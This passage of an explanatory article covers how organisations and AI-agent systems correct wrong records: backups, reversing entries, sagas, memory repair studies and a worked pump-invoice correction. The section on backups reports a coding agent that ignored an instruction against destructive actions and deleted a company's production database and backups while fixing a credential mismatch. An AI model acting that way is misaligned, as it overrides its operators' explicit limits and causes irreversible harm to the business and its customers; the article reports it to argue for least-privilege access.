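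Restoring the old data beside the live database avoids this. Railway, a cloud hosting company, does so when a customer asks for the database as it stood at a chosen moment. A clerk can then copy only the missing rows into the live database.

Snapshots can be useless if an error is discovered too late. In a support thread started by mycal2, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway explained that the customer's data had disappeared before the oldest backup, so every backup had accurately copied an empty database. Railway eventually reconstructed the records from the deleted data.

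Reverting a commit keeps the other work, but it can fail in the same ways as a merge. A later commit may have changed the same lines, or code elsewhere may rely on the reverted change.

Accountants usually correct a wrong entry by adding a reversing entry, which has the same accounts and opposite amounts and is linked to the original. They then enter the correct amount. An auditor can see both the mistake and how the company fixed it. Mnemosyne's append-only log works on the same principle.

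**Sagas** can deal with effects outside the database. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones, each with an operation that can undo its effects. Suppose a shop reserves goods, charges the customer and then fails to book a courier. The saga refunds the charge and releases the goods. The refund doesn't erase the charge, because both still appear on the customer's bank statement.

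*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to plans made by AI agents. *RAC* criticises it for asking a language model to choose the compensating operation and its inputs, since the model may invent either. It would be safer to define the remedy when the company first authorises the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes this, but acknowledges that some effects have no remedy and that one agent's work is hard to undo when it is mixed with other agents' actions.

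*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats items that depend on a wrong record differently according to their kind. It revokes beliefs, withdraws summaries until somebody rebuilds them, records an obligation to compensate for reversible actions, and logs irreversible actions as "leaked". It classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, which is too simple for a payment that the company can cancel only until the bank settles it.

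### Backups within an agent's reach

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and ignored an instruction not to take destructive actions without permission.

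PocketOS had created the agent's access token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete production storage. The ordinary backups were on the same storage volume and were lost with it. The newest backup PocketOS could still find was three months old.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway, which hosted the database, restored the data two days later, apparently in full. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, cites the company's explanation that it used separate offsite "disaster backups". These survived because the agent's token couldn't reach them.

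*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws the same lesson from the loss of a database and its backups. A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't limit what its credentials can do. The paper recommends read-only access by default. An agent that needs to see when the last backup succeeded doesn't need permission to delete the backup.

### Reversals that leave other records stranded

Suppose a customer cancels an order, and an agent reverses the sale and issues a refund. The shipment is a separate record that still depends on the sale. If nobody cancels the shipment, the customer gets both the money and the goods.

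Chang and Geng prevent this with a rule they call dependency-closed compensation. Their gate rejects a reversal if another record still in effect depends on the one being reversed. The agent has to cancel the shipment first, or propose both changes together. If the goods have already left, the company can either wait for their return before refunding the customer, or refund immediately and record that the customer owes it the goods.

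The rule works only if the system has a record that the shipment depends on the sale. If the warehouse runs separate software and nobody has recorded the link, the gate will accept the refund.

### Re-running the affected work

After the reversal, agents have to redo the work that relied on the wrong record. Wang and colleagues compared several ways to do this in 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. They identified the faulty memories for each method. The third column covers only the cases that the method had repaired.

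| Repair method | Correct answer after repair | Failed again when reused | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Ask a model what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace dependencies and re-run the affected steps that the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, but re-run nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

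Re-running only the affected steps gave the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of the repairs failed when the agent used the memory again. For a payment, the lower failure rate is probably worth the extra model calls.

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every dependent item before rebuilding any. It returns an item to use only after the item passes validation and everything it depends on has been repaired. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available, while MemoRepair left none when provenance was complete.

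However, MemoRepair did not restore much of the withdrawn material. After a correction, it restored 45.1% of the potentially repairable items on one benchmark and 33.1% on another. After a deletion, it restored only 22.4% and 5.1%, partly because some items can't be rebuilt without the deleted source. Replacing a wrong record therefore saves more of the work that depends on it than deleting it does.

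The new results are proposals, so they need the same checks as any other proposal. Otherwise a hurried repair could add a second error to the ledger.

### Correcting the pump invoice

The company paid 4,800 dollars for 12 pumps, but only 10 arrived. An agent that keeps the stock at 20 pumps saw 12 in the ledger and ordered 8 more.

A clerk should call the supplier before changing anything permanently. If the two missing pumps are on a truck, the payment and the new order will both turn out to be right, and the ledger needs only a temporary correction. Suppose instead that the supplier never sent them and agrees to refund 800 dollars. These are the corrections to the books:

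| Step | Stock | Owed to supplier | Refund due | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance after the wrong entry and the payment | $4,800 | $0 | $0 | −$4,800 |
| Reverse the wrong entry | −$4,800 | −$4,800 | – | – |
| Enter 10 pumps | +$4,000 | +$4,000 | – | – |
| Move the overpayment to "refund due" | – | +$800 | +$800 | – |
| Receive the refund | – | – | −$800 | +$800 |
| Final balance | $4,000 | $0 | $0 | −$4,000 |

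The clerk doesn't reverse the payment entry, because the company did send the money. If the supplier goes bankrupt before refunding the 800 dollars, the company loses that money, and no change to the database can recover it.

Other records need correcting too:

- **Stock quantity:** change the ledger from 12 pumps to 10, and leave the warehouse's count alone because it is the evidence.
- **Original order:** cancel the two missing pumps. Otherwise the supplier may refund them and still ship them.
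- **New order:** increase it from 8 pumps to 10.
- **Reports and summaries:** regenerate any that include the wrong entry. A monthly report would show 800 dollars of stock that should have been a refund due.
- **Agents:** tell the reordering agent, and any other agent that read the entry, to discard the old quantity from its notes.

The longer the error goes unnoticed, the more the company has to fix. Before the payment, the company would only have had to correct the ledger and its stock quantity. After the payment, it also has to recover 800 dollars, and once the reordering agent has acted, it has to change an order with a supplier.

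The last step is to fix the cause, in this case by making the three-way match compulsory for every stock purchase. Running the match on past entries may reveal other overpayments. The pump invoice should also become a permanent test, in which the entry for 12 pumps must fail and the entry for 10 must pass.
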